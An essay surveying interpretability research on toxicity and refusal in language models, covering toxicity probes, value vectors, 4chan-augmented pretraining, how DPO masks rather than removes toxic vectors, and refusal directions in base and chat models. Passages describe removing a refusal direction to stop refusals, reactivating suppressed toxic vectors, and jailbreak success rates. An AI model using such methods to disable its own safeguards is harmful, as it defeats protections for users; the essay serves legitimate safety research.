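How good the probe's accuracy is depends on how many of the comments were toxic. If 10% were toxic, the probe would have made only 40% fewer errors than a classifier that always answers "non-toxic", and if 6% were, it would have done no better than that classifier. The accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence, and how the researchers used the probe's direction matters more.

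Lee and colleagues used the probe to search GPT-2 medium's weights. They collected 128 of the model's 98,304 value vectors from those most similar to the probe's direction. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Then they looked at which words each collected vector promotes.

Many of the value vectors have a recognisable theme. One in layer 19 promotes swear words together with "garbage" and "trash". One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful", "coward" and "unacceptable". Others promote sexual vocabulary.

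Some of this was inevitable, because the words closest to the probe's direction are obscenities, and vectors that point roughly the same way tend to promote similar words. But that didn't guarantee that individual value vectors would have such clear themes, or that some would mainly promote contemptuous words that aren't swear words. The labels had no influence on the value vectors, which were already in the model before the probe was trained.

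The researchers stacked the 128 vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find a small set of directions that account for most of the variation among them. The first direction mixes swearing with insults like "losers". The second and third are mostly about sex. The researchers attribute the third's strongly gendered vocabulary to the dataset and the model. "Toxicity" in GPT-2 medium is thus several things that Jigsaw's labels happen to group together.

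The toxic value vectors that Lee and colleagues list all lie in layers 12 to 19, in the second half of the network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports something similar for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, where toxicity and sentiment become clearly separable in later layers and truthfulness is clearest in the middle. (Google's chat version has a different name, so this is presumably the base model.)

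Lee and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the text GPT-2 medium generates. They gave it 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit extremely toxic text and subtracted a multiple of one vector from the residual stream at the last layer during generation. The table shows the toxicity of the continuations, scored from 0 to 1 by Perspective API, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

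| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| One value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| First direction from the decomposition | 0.268 | 23.48 |

Subtracting the probe direction removed 46% of the toxicity, and subtracting the single value vector removed a third. Perplexity rose by 7 to 9%, and the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real ones about as much as before, so the model hadn't just become incoherent. With the layer-19 vector subtracted, GPT-2 medium continued "You are such a piece of" with "work", and "Holy" with "Cow!".

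These examples also point to a weakness in the experiment. Almost no processing remains after the last layer, so subtracting a vector there mainly lowers each word's score in proportion to how well the word matches the vector, by about the same amount in any context. This is close to a graded banned-word list. Perspective API may also rely too much on individual words, as Schick and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that these directions promote toxic words, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 medium uses a general idea of toxicity to predict the next word. Intervening at earlier layers would test that better.

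### What happens when pretraining includes more abuse

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that models pretrained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. Similarly, Schick and colleagues had found that self-debiasing reduced stereotyping more in RoBERTa than in BERT, and they suspected this was because RoBERTa had seen much more biased text.

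Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea by pretraining models from scratch. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

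where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, subtracting one unit of toxicity also takes away 0.8 units of that concept. The less entangled a direction is, the less damage one does by removing it.

The first experiment used a toy transformer with a 4-dimensional residual stream and data containing 12 features. With that many features in 4 dimensions, the average entanglement can't go below 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. When the researchers made some features rare in the training data, those features became more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as more examples were added back. If toxicity behaves the same way, filtering toxic text out of the training data leaves a model with a representation of toxicity that is more entangled with other features.

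For the real experiment, the researchers used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each level. They trained every model on the same amount of text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe on every attention head in the model with no 4chan data and in the one with 25%, using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minorities. Average accuracy was higher in the 4chan model by only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, though the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). They put more weight on the 4chan model having more heads with especially high accuracy, since those are the useful ones for steering.

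Of the 50 words closest to the toxicity direction in each model, about 6 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan data and 11 in the model trained with it. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock". It also includes "Jew" and "Jews", which suggests that the model had partly learned to associate toxicity with mentions of the people 4chan posters abuse.

The effect on detoxification was large, even though the gain was only one percentage point. The researchers compared the clean model with the one that had 10% 4chan data, using prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, which Schick and Lee had also used. Steering here means shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

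| Treatment | Clean, ToxiGen | 10% 4chan, ToxiGen | Clean, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

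The 4chan model was the more toxic of the two without treatment, as one would expect, but the less toxic after every treatment. The first four rows are base models and the last two are fine-tuned models, so the benefit extends beyond steering, though it was small for supervised fine-tuning.

The figure of 2.6 for strong steering is partly misleading, because strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, increasing its perplexity by more than 80%. The clean model's perplexity rose by about a third. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it raised the loss by 0.03 in both models. On ToxiGen, it reduced toxicity by 12% in the clean model and 67% in the 4chan model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

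The 4chan data seems to have made toxicity in general easier to find and remove. The model might instead have learned 4chan's distinctive style as a separate register that is easy to switch off, but that should only have reduced its toxicity to the clean model's level. After steering, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the steered clean model.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's. The researchers warn that the best amount will differ for other models, and these were small and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens. They also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and on 38.5% with the 4chan model, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

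### How early the distinctions appear

Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, which researchers can use to see when a representation forms. The most detailed recent study, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), covers moral language, which includes toxic language. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open base model.

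One set of probes distinguished between sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes began to work at step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the model's pretraining. By step 4,000, their average accuracy was about 95%. Because the sentences in each pair differ by a single loaded word, the probes may have needed only to detect vocabulary.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a harder set in which mild words change the moral meaning of an action. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" her younger brother or to "humiliate" him. Probes began to work on these pairs at around step 5,000, later than for sentiment (2,000) and slightly earlier than for grammatical errors (6,000). A classifier based only on which words occur could still get 63% of them right. For a more convincing test, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on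 three types of sentence and tried it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The probe still worked, so OLMo-2 1B represents something about moral meaning beyond particular words.

The same caution applies to Lee's probe. Toxic comments contain a lot of obscenities, so a probe could classify many comments correctly just by detecting obscenities.

Probe accuracy stops changing after the first few thousand steps, so it is a poor guide to the rest of training. Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how fragile a representation is by adding random noise to the activations and finding the smallest amount that pushes the probe's accuracy below 60%. In one comparison, a base model received extra training on either moral stories or flat statements like "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy was about 75% in both cases, but the flat statements left 10 of the model's 16 layers fragile,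 compared with 6 or 7 for natural text.

These representations also appear too early to come from alignment fine-tuning. A model that separates moral from neutral sentences after 0.1% of pretraining is unlikely to have needed much chatbot text either.

### Whether this amounts to awareness

Several of these researchers describe their results in words usually used for people. Schick and colleagues wrote that pretrained models "recognize" the toxicity of what they produce. Li and colleagues hoped that toxic data would give a model "better self-awareness when it generates toxic content", and compared the model to a speaker who offends people without realising how many ways there are to do so.

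Self-diagnosis presents a text in quotation marks and works the same way whether or not the model wrote it. T5 got the best score, although it hadn't written any of the sentences.

Whether a model is "aware" of toxicity is harder to assess. We usually expect people to hesitate when they are aware that a remark is cruel. But a model has to represent abuse to predict abusive text, so finding that representation is not evidence that the model is averse to abuse.

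The experiments support the objection that representing toxicity well does not bring aversion to it. Lee and colleagues used their probe to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, then used it in the opposite direction to generate thousands of toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences as training data for DPO. Self-debiasing works only because GPT-2 XL writes more toxic text after a sentence announcing it. The researchers chose to penalise the words that this sentence made more likely, and reversing the sign would have favoured them. Li's models are the clearest case, because the 4chan model represented toxicity better but was more toxic than the other model until someone intervened.

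The best reply is that awareness doesn't have to include aversion, since a bully may know that he is being cruel. In this weaker sense, being aware of something means having the information available for many purposes, such as answering questions and controlling what one does. (None of these experiments address whether a model experiences anything.) The larger base models partly meet this standard because, unlike a thermostat's temperature reading, their knowledge of toxicity can be put to new uses. What GPT-2 XL learned about toxicity to predict text also lets it answer a plain-English question about toxicity, though not very reliably, and a written description is enough to use that knowledge to make toxic words less likely.

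People's writing contains objections to abuse as well as abuse, so a model trained on it can also learn what sort of writer avoids insults. Li and colleagues put an instruction to be respectful in front of the prompts for a base model trained on 10% 4chan data. Without any fine-tuning or changes to its activations, the model's toxicity score fell from 49.5 to 29.1 on ToxiGen and from 46.1 to 24.8 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model trained without 4chan data improved less on ToxiGen and hardly at all on RealToxicityPrompts.

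If the context suggests a writer who would avoid toxicity, a base model can write as if toxicity counted against a continuation. When the context introduces a threat or an insult, the same model makes abuse more likely. The selection view would predict both behaviors. They fall well short of a standing aversion to toxicity, and calling them "awareness" without that qualification invites people to assume the model has such an aversion.

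## What preference training does to toxicity representations

The toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium, a base model, formed during pretraining. DPO can make the model write much less toxic text, but in an experiment by Lee and colleagues it did not do so by erasing these vectors, which it left almost unchanged.

### Training GPT-2 medium to be less toxic

For DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2 medium wrote the preferred text in each pair by taking the most likely token at every step. It also wrote the rejected text, but with PPLM, a technique that attaches a classifier to a model and shifts the model's activations as it writes to raise the classifier's score. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe as the classifier, which pushed the rejected text towards toxicity.

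With P and N for the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the non-toxic and the toxic text, the DPO loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

where β was 0.1.

People often say that DPO penalises distance from the original model, although the formula has no separate term for this. The penalty comes from the way the loss is derived. At RLHF's exact optimum, a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and solving for the score gives

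r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant

and the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Putting this score into the reward model's loss makes the constant cancel and leaves the DPO loss. DPO therefore aims at the same compromise as RLHF between following the preferences and staying close to the starting model.

The researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after only about 6,000 pairs. On the 1,199 prompts from their steering experiment, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, slightly below the 0.245 they got by subtracting the probe direction from the model before preference training. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.34.

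After preference training, GPT-2 medium continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". The obscenity it had ranked first before training still ranked third.

### A small shift that keeps the toxic vectors quiet

Lee and colleagues compared every parameter before and after training. Each one, including the toxic vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. A vector can gain a perpendicular component of 14% of its length and still be above that threshold, but the average difference in norm was also below 0.00001.

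Preference training changed how strongly the toxic vectors were activated. With GELU, a value vector's coefficient is positive only when its key's dot product with the residual stream is positive, so each key defines half of the space in which its value vector promotes its words. Suppose the dot product for a toxic vector's key is 1.5, which gives a coefficient of 1.40. If training shifts the residual stream so that the dot product drops by 2, to −0.5, the coefficient becomes −0.15, and the unchanged value vector makes its insults slightly less likely.

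The researchers measured coefficients over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts and found that those of the toxic vectors had dropped after DPO. They also took 295 prompts after which GPT-2 medium's next word was a particular obscenity, and applied the model's output step at every layer to read off that word's probability. In the original model, a few MLPs accounted for most of the increase in that probability, and after DPO they raised it far less. In layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, DPO had moved the residual streams for different prompts in much the same direction, so the researchers call the shift an offset.

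The offset is the sum of many tiny weight changes in the preceding layers. However, when Lee and colleagues compared the offset with the changes in individual value vectors, they found that most of the vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to the offset.

Small changes to value vectors can add up to a large offset, even when the vectors move against it, because most of their coefficients are slightly negative at any given moment. Suppose the offset points in a direction d, and a value vector with a coefficient of −0.15 moves by 0.001 *against* d. Its contribution to the residual stream changes by −0.15 × −0.001, or 0.00015 *along* d. More than 70,000 value vectors come before layer 19, and if 70,000 of them changed this way, the total would be 10.5. Gradient descent produces this pattern because it changes each value vector in proportion to that vector's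 coefficient, including its sign.

A single shared offset is also a natural result of this kind of training. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows why in the simplest case, where the two texts differ only in the next token. The gap between the log-probabilities of "work" and an obscenity is the dot product of the final residual stream with the difference between the two words' vectors, so widening the gap amounts to moving the stream along that difference. Pairs of polite and rude words probably share much of this difference, and *MetaSteer* treats the effect of DPO as approximately one fixed direction added to the final vector. For longer texts, this equality is exact only at the token where the texts diverge.

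The way Lee and colleagues made their pairs probably helped too. They generated the rejected texts by pushing GPT-2 medium's activations towards toxicity, and about the simplest way to make such texts less likely is to push the activations the other way. Pairs of real comments might have required a more complicated change.

When the researchers reactivated the toxic vectors in the trained model, its toxicity returned to 0.458. This shows that the vectors could still produce toxic text, but it does not show that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by silencing them.

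### The neurons that the first account left out

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, tested whether silencing alone could reproduce the effect of DPO. They used the same model, prompts and probe, and described the MLPs in terms of neurons, where a neuron is one key together with its value vector and its activation is the coefficient.

The researchers first set the activations of the most toxic neurons to zero in the original GPT-2 medium. Zeroing the top 100 lowered toxicity only from 0.453 to 0.403, and zeroing the top 1,000 lowered it less, to 0.436. Many toxic neurons have small negative activations, which make toxic words less likely, so zeroing them removes that effect. Zeroing 1,000 neurons with only positive activations lowered toxicity to 0.320 but raised perplexity to 30. None of these interventions came close to the 0.208 that DPO achieved.

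Yang and colleagues then divided the neurons into four groups by whether their value vectors point towards the probe direction ("toxic") or away from it ("anti-toxic"), and by the sign of their activation. A neuron in any of these groups can come to write less toxicity into the residual stream. For instance, an anti-toxic neuron with a negative activation adds toxicity, because the minus sign flips its vector, and it adds less if its activation moves closer to zero.

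To test each group, they copied its average activations from the DPO-trained model into the original model, a method called activation patching, and measured the toxicity of the resulting text. The table gives their figures for GPT-2 medium. They report only a combined share for the last two groups.

| Neuron group | Change after DPO | Share of the reduction along the probe direction | Toxicity with this group patched |
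|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | Less positive | 31.8% | 0.335 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | Less negative | 37.3% | 0.410 |
| Toxic, negative activation | More negative | 30.9% with the group below | 0.413 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | More positive | 30.9% with the group above | 0.455 |

The first row shows the mechanism that Lee and colleagues described. Patching the first two groups reduced toxicity to 0.239, close to DPO's level, and patching all four reduced it to 0.114, well below that level.

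The percentages are shares of the total reduction in toxicity, so they leave out the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO. In GPT-2 medium, about 58% of neurons wrote less toxicity and the rest wrote more. The reductions totaled 48.0, but the increases cancelled all but 7.2 of that. The 31.8% is a share of the 48.0, or about 15, which is twice the net change. The patching results are easier to interpret. On its own, the first group reproduced 48% of DPO's effect on the toxicity score, the largest single contribution.

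In a 2025 revision, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, the researchers retrained GPT-2 medium and added three larger base models. Andrew Lee, who led the study they were criticising, had joined them. They now attributed between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect to toxic neurons, depending on the model. This figure is lower partly because it counts only neurons whose value vectors promote recognisably toxic words. The four groups appeared in every model. They contributed about equally in Llama-3.1-8B, but the first two groups in the table accounted for most of the effect in the other three models.

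The researchers also measured the correlation between how toxic a neuron was and how far DPO had shifted its activation, and found it was 0.004 or less in all four models. So DPO shifted activations throughout the network rather than singling out the toxic neurons. The shifts look nearly random, with a slight overall tendency away from toxicity.

Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity without training the model by changing its activations slightly. They took the 55% of neurons that aligned best with the probe and multiplied each one's activation by 0.99 or 1.01, whichever would lower toxicity.

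| Base model | Untreated | After DPO | Four groups patched | Activations edited by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The edit matched or beat DPO in every model. It left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO roughly doubled it in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real ones. The edit worked about as well when the researchers replaced the probe with a direction made by subtracting five pleasantries, such as "thanks" and "welcome", from five obscenities. Toxicity in these experiments is therefore largely a matter of vocabulary, though one direction doesn't fully capture it. When Yang and colleagues split it into separate directions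 for curse words, milder insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of GPT-2 medium's value vectors pointed towards one direction and away from another, so the four groups no longer made sense.

The two accounts are more alike than the argument between them suggests, since both describe many small changes that add up to a shift in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues emphasised that this shift stops toxic vectors from firing later in the network. But a shift away from the probe direction also directly lowers the scores of toxic words, whether or not any toxic vector responds to it, and Yang's groups capture this effect as well. In both accounts the toxic vectors remain after training, and Yang and colleagues describe the model's harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked".

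### Why ordinary preference data did much less

Chat model developers do not usually build a dataset around toxicity. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) applied a more typical training sequence to four base models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected response. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, they trained one copy of each model with DPO and another with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF.

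Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, then fell after DPO or PPO. The net effect was negligible, even when the researchers used harmless prompts or instructed the models to be rude.

The data explain most of this. The same automatic detector that scored the models gave the chosen responses an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18. Supervised fine-tuning therefore taught the models to imitate some toxic text. The second stage favoured the less toxic response in most pairs, but by a small margin, and the pairs also differed in many other ways, such as usefulness. Lee built pairs to differ in toxicity and little else, and skipped the supervised stage.

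The measurements differ as well. Lee and colleagues averaged toxicity over continuations, while *More RLHF, More Trust?* used the most toxic of five continuations for each prompt, which hides moderate improvements. If training cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 40% to 30%, the chance that at least one of five is toxic would fall only from 92% to 83%, assuming the five are independent.

The training was strong enough to change other behaviour a great deal, even though the learning rate for the two largest models was only 0.00000002. The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%. The models also became better at recognising immoral actions, missing about 57% of them before training and about 40% after.

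The models wrote no less abuse, and this last result doesn't establish that their moral judgement improved. The test asked whether each action was wrong, and every action was, so a model that always answered "Yes" would get full marks. The stereotype test counted agreement, also a "Yes", as bias. A growing tendency to say yes would account for both changes, and the researchers suspect that training on helpfulness made the models more agreeable.

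The effect of preference training also depends on the base model. In the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, DPO reduced toxicity far more in the model that had seen 4chan posts in pretraining. So there is no general answer to how much preference training reduces toxicity. The mechanism that Lee and Yang studied appears when the preference data are about toxicity and the base model produces a lot of toxic text.

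### Training that might remove the representation

The toxic vectors were still in the weights after DPO, but that doesn't show whether probes can still read toxicity from the activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, respond to toxic online comments, and fitted probes on its activations to distinguish toxic responses from non-toxic ones. After fine-tuning the model, they fitted new probes. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

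| Training | Share of toxic responses | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | not given |
| DPO, pairs ranked by a text classifier | 0.11 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by one probe | 0.14 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ten probes | 0.15 | 0.992 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments | 0.38 | 0.958 |

Ordinary DPO, in the second row, halved the toxicity and made it much harder to detect from the activations. This is the best evidence that DPO can disturb the representation itself, but it is weak. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and call the results noisy. Only 11% of responses were toxic, so new probes had few toxic examples to learn from, and the remaining cases may be mild ones that are hard for any probe to detect.

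The third and fourth rows are surprising because one might expect a model trained against a probe to learn to evade it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when probe scores determine which response is preferred, the model can satisfy the training signal only by keeping the difference between toxic and non-toxic responses detectable by the probes.

Another approach, unlearning, deliberately targets the representation. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) fitted a toxicity probe at each of nine layers and fine-tuned the model to remove the component of its activations on toxic text along each probe's direction. The loss is the squared dot product of activation and direction, summed over the layers. A second term keeps activations on Wikipedia text unchanged. Nine directions were necessary because toxicity "rotates" across layers.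 In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5.

On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (base versions, judging by their names), this lowered toxicity by 6 to 24%. When the researchers instead reused the objective they had designed to remove dangerous knowledge, which pushes a model's activations on certain topics towards a random direction, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3%. But DPO cut toxicity by about half in Yang's experiments, two of which used the same models. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but attacking the readable directions seems to have reduced toxicity less than DPO, which leaves such directions mostly in place.

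One reason may be that erasing the direction a probe found doesn't erase the information. A representation can be spread over many directions. The probe finds the one that best separates the examples, and a new probe may well find another.

Atil and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the direction for truthfulness is nearly the same in a base model and its chat version, while the direction for refusal shifts substantially. If toxicity behaves like truthfulness, a chat model inherits its representation of toxicity from pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it how to respond to toxicity.

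### What small changes can show

DPO favours solutions close to the original model, so we should expect it to leave most of the model's components in place, whatever they do. The intact toxic vectors are therefore weaker evidence for the override view than they seem.

Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why the changes were so small and widely spread. They contrast their result with earlier work on fine-tuning without such a penalty, in which models acquired localised "wrappers" in their last layers. Yang and colleagues give the same explanation for the diffuse shifts they saw. In their revised experiments, they added another penalty on distance and tuned it for each model to protect its general writing ability.

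The penalty can't be the whole explanation. It applies to a model's output probabilities, and two networks with very different weights can give the same outputs. It is also rather weak at a β of 0.1. Reducing the loss on a pair from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.05 requires changing the odds between the two texts by a factor of e³⁰, or e per token over a 30-token continuation.

The learning rate probably mattered at least as much. Lee's 6,000 pairs, in batches of four, make about 1,500 updates. With Lee's optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which was one millionth. Even a weight that every update pushed the same way would have moved by only about 0.0015. The toxic vectors could therefore hardly have changed under these settings, whether they represented a suppressed value or only vocabulary.

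DPO left everything else in GPT-2 medium nearly unchanged too. If the model has vectors that promote place names, their cosine similarity before and after training also stayed above 0.99, but that wouldn't show that the model has a suppressed interest in geography. A defender of the override view can reply that DPO targeted toxicity, not place names, and that the means of producing toxic text remained afterwards, with an obscenity still ranked third among the possible next words. This reply has some merit, because a disposition is partly a matter of how easily the behaviour can be brought out, and toxicity was still easy to bring out after DPO.

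The original GPT-2 medium wrote insults after prompts that researchers had selected because they elicit insults, but it was not disposed to be abusive in general. After sentences from Wikipedia it wrote encyclopaedia prose, so Lee's team could use those continuations as the preferred half of every training pair. After training, the model could still continue a quarrel realistically but was somewhat less likely to do so. Calling this a suppressed value would require evidence that the model leaned towards abuse more than its context warranted. The toxic vectors are not evidence of this, because an accurate predictor with no leaning either way would need them too.

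A useful control experiment would use the same settings to train GPT-2 medium against something nobody regards as a value, such as British spelling or mentions of food, and check for the same signature of unchanged vectors and a small offset. If the signature appeared, it would reflect how DPO works and would not be evidence about values. If toxicity were much harder to shift than mentions of food, or if more of it remained after training, that would be evidence for something like a disposition.

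These experiments give little support to the selection view either. An offset that is much the same for every prompt looks more like a general suppression of rude words than the selection of a character, who might swear in one setting and not in another. But Lee's training texts were continuations of encyclopaedia sentences and had no assistant, user or particular speaker, so there was hardly a character to select.

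## Refusals in base models and the problem of contaminated training data

Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests as well as to write less toxic text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reported in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models also refuse harmful requests, although researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to do so only during fine-tuning. These refusals could still result from the fine-tuning of other models, because recent pretraining data can include text that chatbots wrote.

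### How often base models refuse

Kissane and his co-authors gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% of the harmful instructions and 3% of the harmless ones.

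The three base models refused an average of 3% of the harmless requests, so none of them can have refused more than about a tenth. They were therefore responding to something about the harmful requests, since a model that apologised whatever it read would have refused both kinds.

Identifying refusals by their opening phrases misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it doesn't distinguish objections to a request from claims not to understand it.

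Base models often continue a request instead of answering it, so the researchers had to format the text as a conversation. For Qwen, they used the chat version's template, which opens and closes each turn with special markers. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its chat template, so they added colons and changed the replying party's name from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they put "USER:" before the request and "ASSISTANT:" after it. They left out the introduction that its chat version, Vicuna, normally receives, which describes an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers".

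These formats indicate who is about to speak, which can affect whether the model refuses more than the request itself does. In a comment under the post, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in the plain format and all of them when Vicuna's introduction was added in front. Many of the extra refusals were claims of incompetence, and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the introduction may have made Pythia worse at answering any request.

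Other base models refuse less than the three in the post. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used a similar format and list of phrases in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while the chat version refused 98% of the harmful ones. Labunets (2026) reports in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the base version of OLMo 2 1B rarely refused, while the versions from every later training stage refused nearly all harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

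### The refusal direction

Refusal rates don't show whether a base model and its chat version refuse by the same internal means. To find out, researchers have used a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. One runs harmful and harmless instructions through a model, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

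r = mean(x | harmful instruction) − mean(x | harmless instruction)

The refusal direction, r, is the model's mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean activation on harmless ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English. If activations average 3 along some axis for the harmful instructions and 1 for the harmless ones, r has a component of 2 along that axis.

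Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction r from 32 pairs of instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat version. When they added a multiple of either direction to the base model's residual stream, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. The same method could also make the models refuse harmless requests. Removing the direction largely stopped refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not in LLaMA 1. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma.

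Arditi's team had similarly found that base models' activations point along the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and much less so on harmless ones. They inferred that fine-tuning repurposes a direction that already exists in the base model.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because r compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers. Part of r may represent only that a request is harmful. Base models already represent toxicity and moral disapproval, so they would probably have such a direction even if they never refused anything. Adding the chat model's vector to a base model shows that the vector can make the base model refuse, but the base model may not rely on that vector without the intervention.

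Du and colleagues tried the reverse transfer, from base model to chat model. They gave chat models harmless requests and added either the chat model's own refusal direction or its base model's. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model then refused.

| Fine-tuned model | Nothing added | Own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 3 | 68 | 27 |
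| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised stage only | 1 | 100 | 85 |

In three of the four models, the direction from the base model had much less effect than the model's own direction. Du's truthfulness probes did transfer, however. Probes trained on the Llama base model classified the chat model's activations with an accuracy within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own probes, so the team's methods can detect a match when there is one.

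Du's team added each vector at its original length, so a base direction might have had little effect just because it was short. In Llama, they also took the base direction from a different token position, which complicates the comparison. Length doesn't matter when removing a direction, and removing the base direction from the chat model also did little in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, it worked nearly as well as removing the chat model's own direction, which suggests that Qwen's base and chat versions share a mechanism. To explain the unusual result for the supervised-only Llama model, Du and colleagues suspect that it was readier to refuse in general and that later training reduced this tendency.

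The most precise comparison uses OLMo-3-7B, whose training data is open. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the refusal directions of the model's base and chat versions. Unrelated directions in a space with as many dimensions would average 0.012, and a stricter baseline, which accounts for how the model's activations vary, rarely exceeded 0.070. The base model's refusal direction is therefore related to the chat model's, but the two are about 81 degrees apart. Across 13 checkpoints from late pretraining, the base direction stabilized without getting closer to the chat model's.

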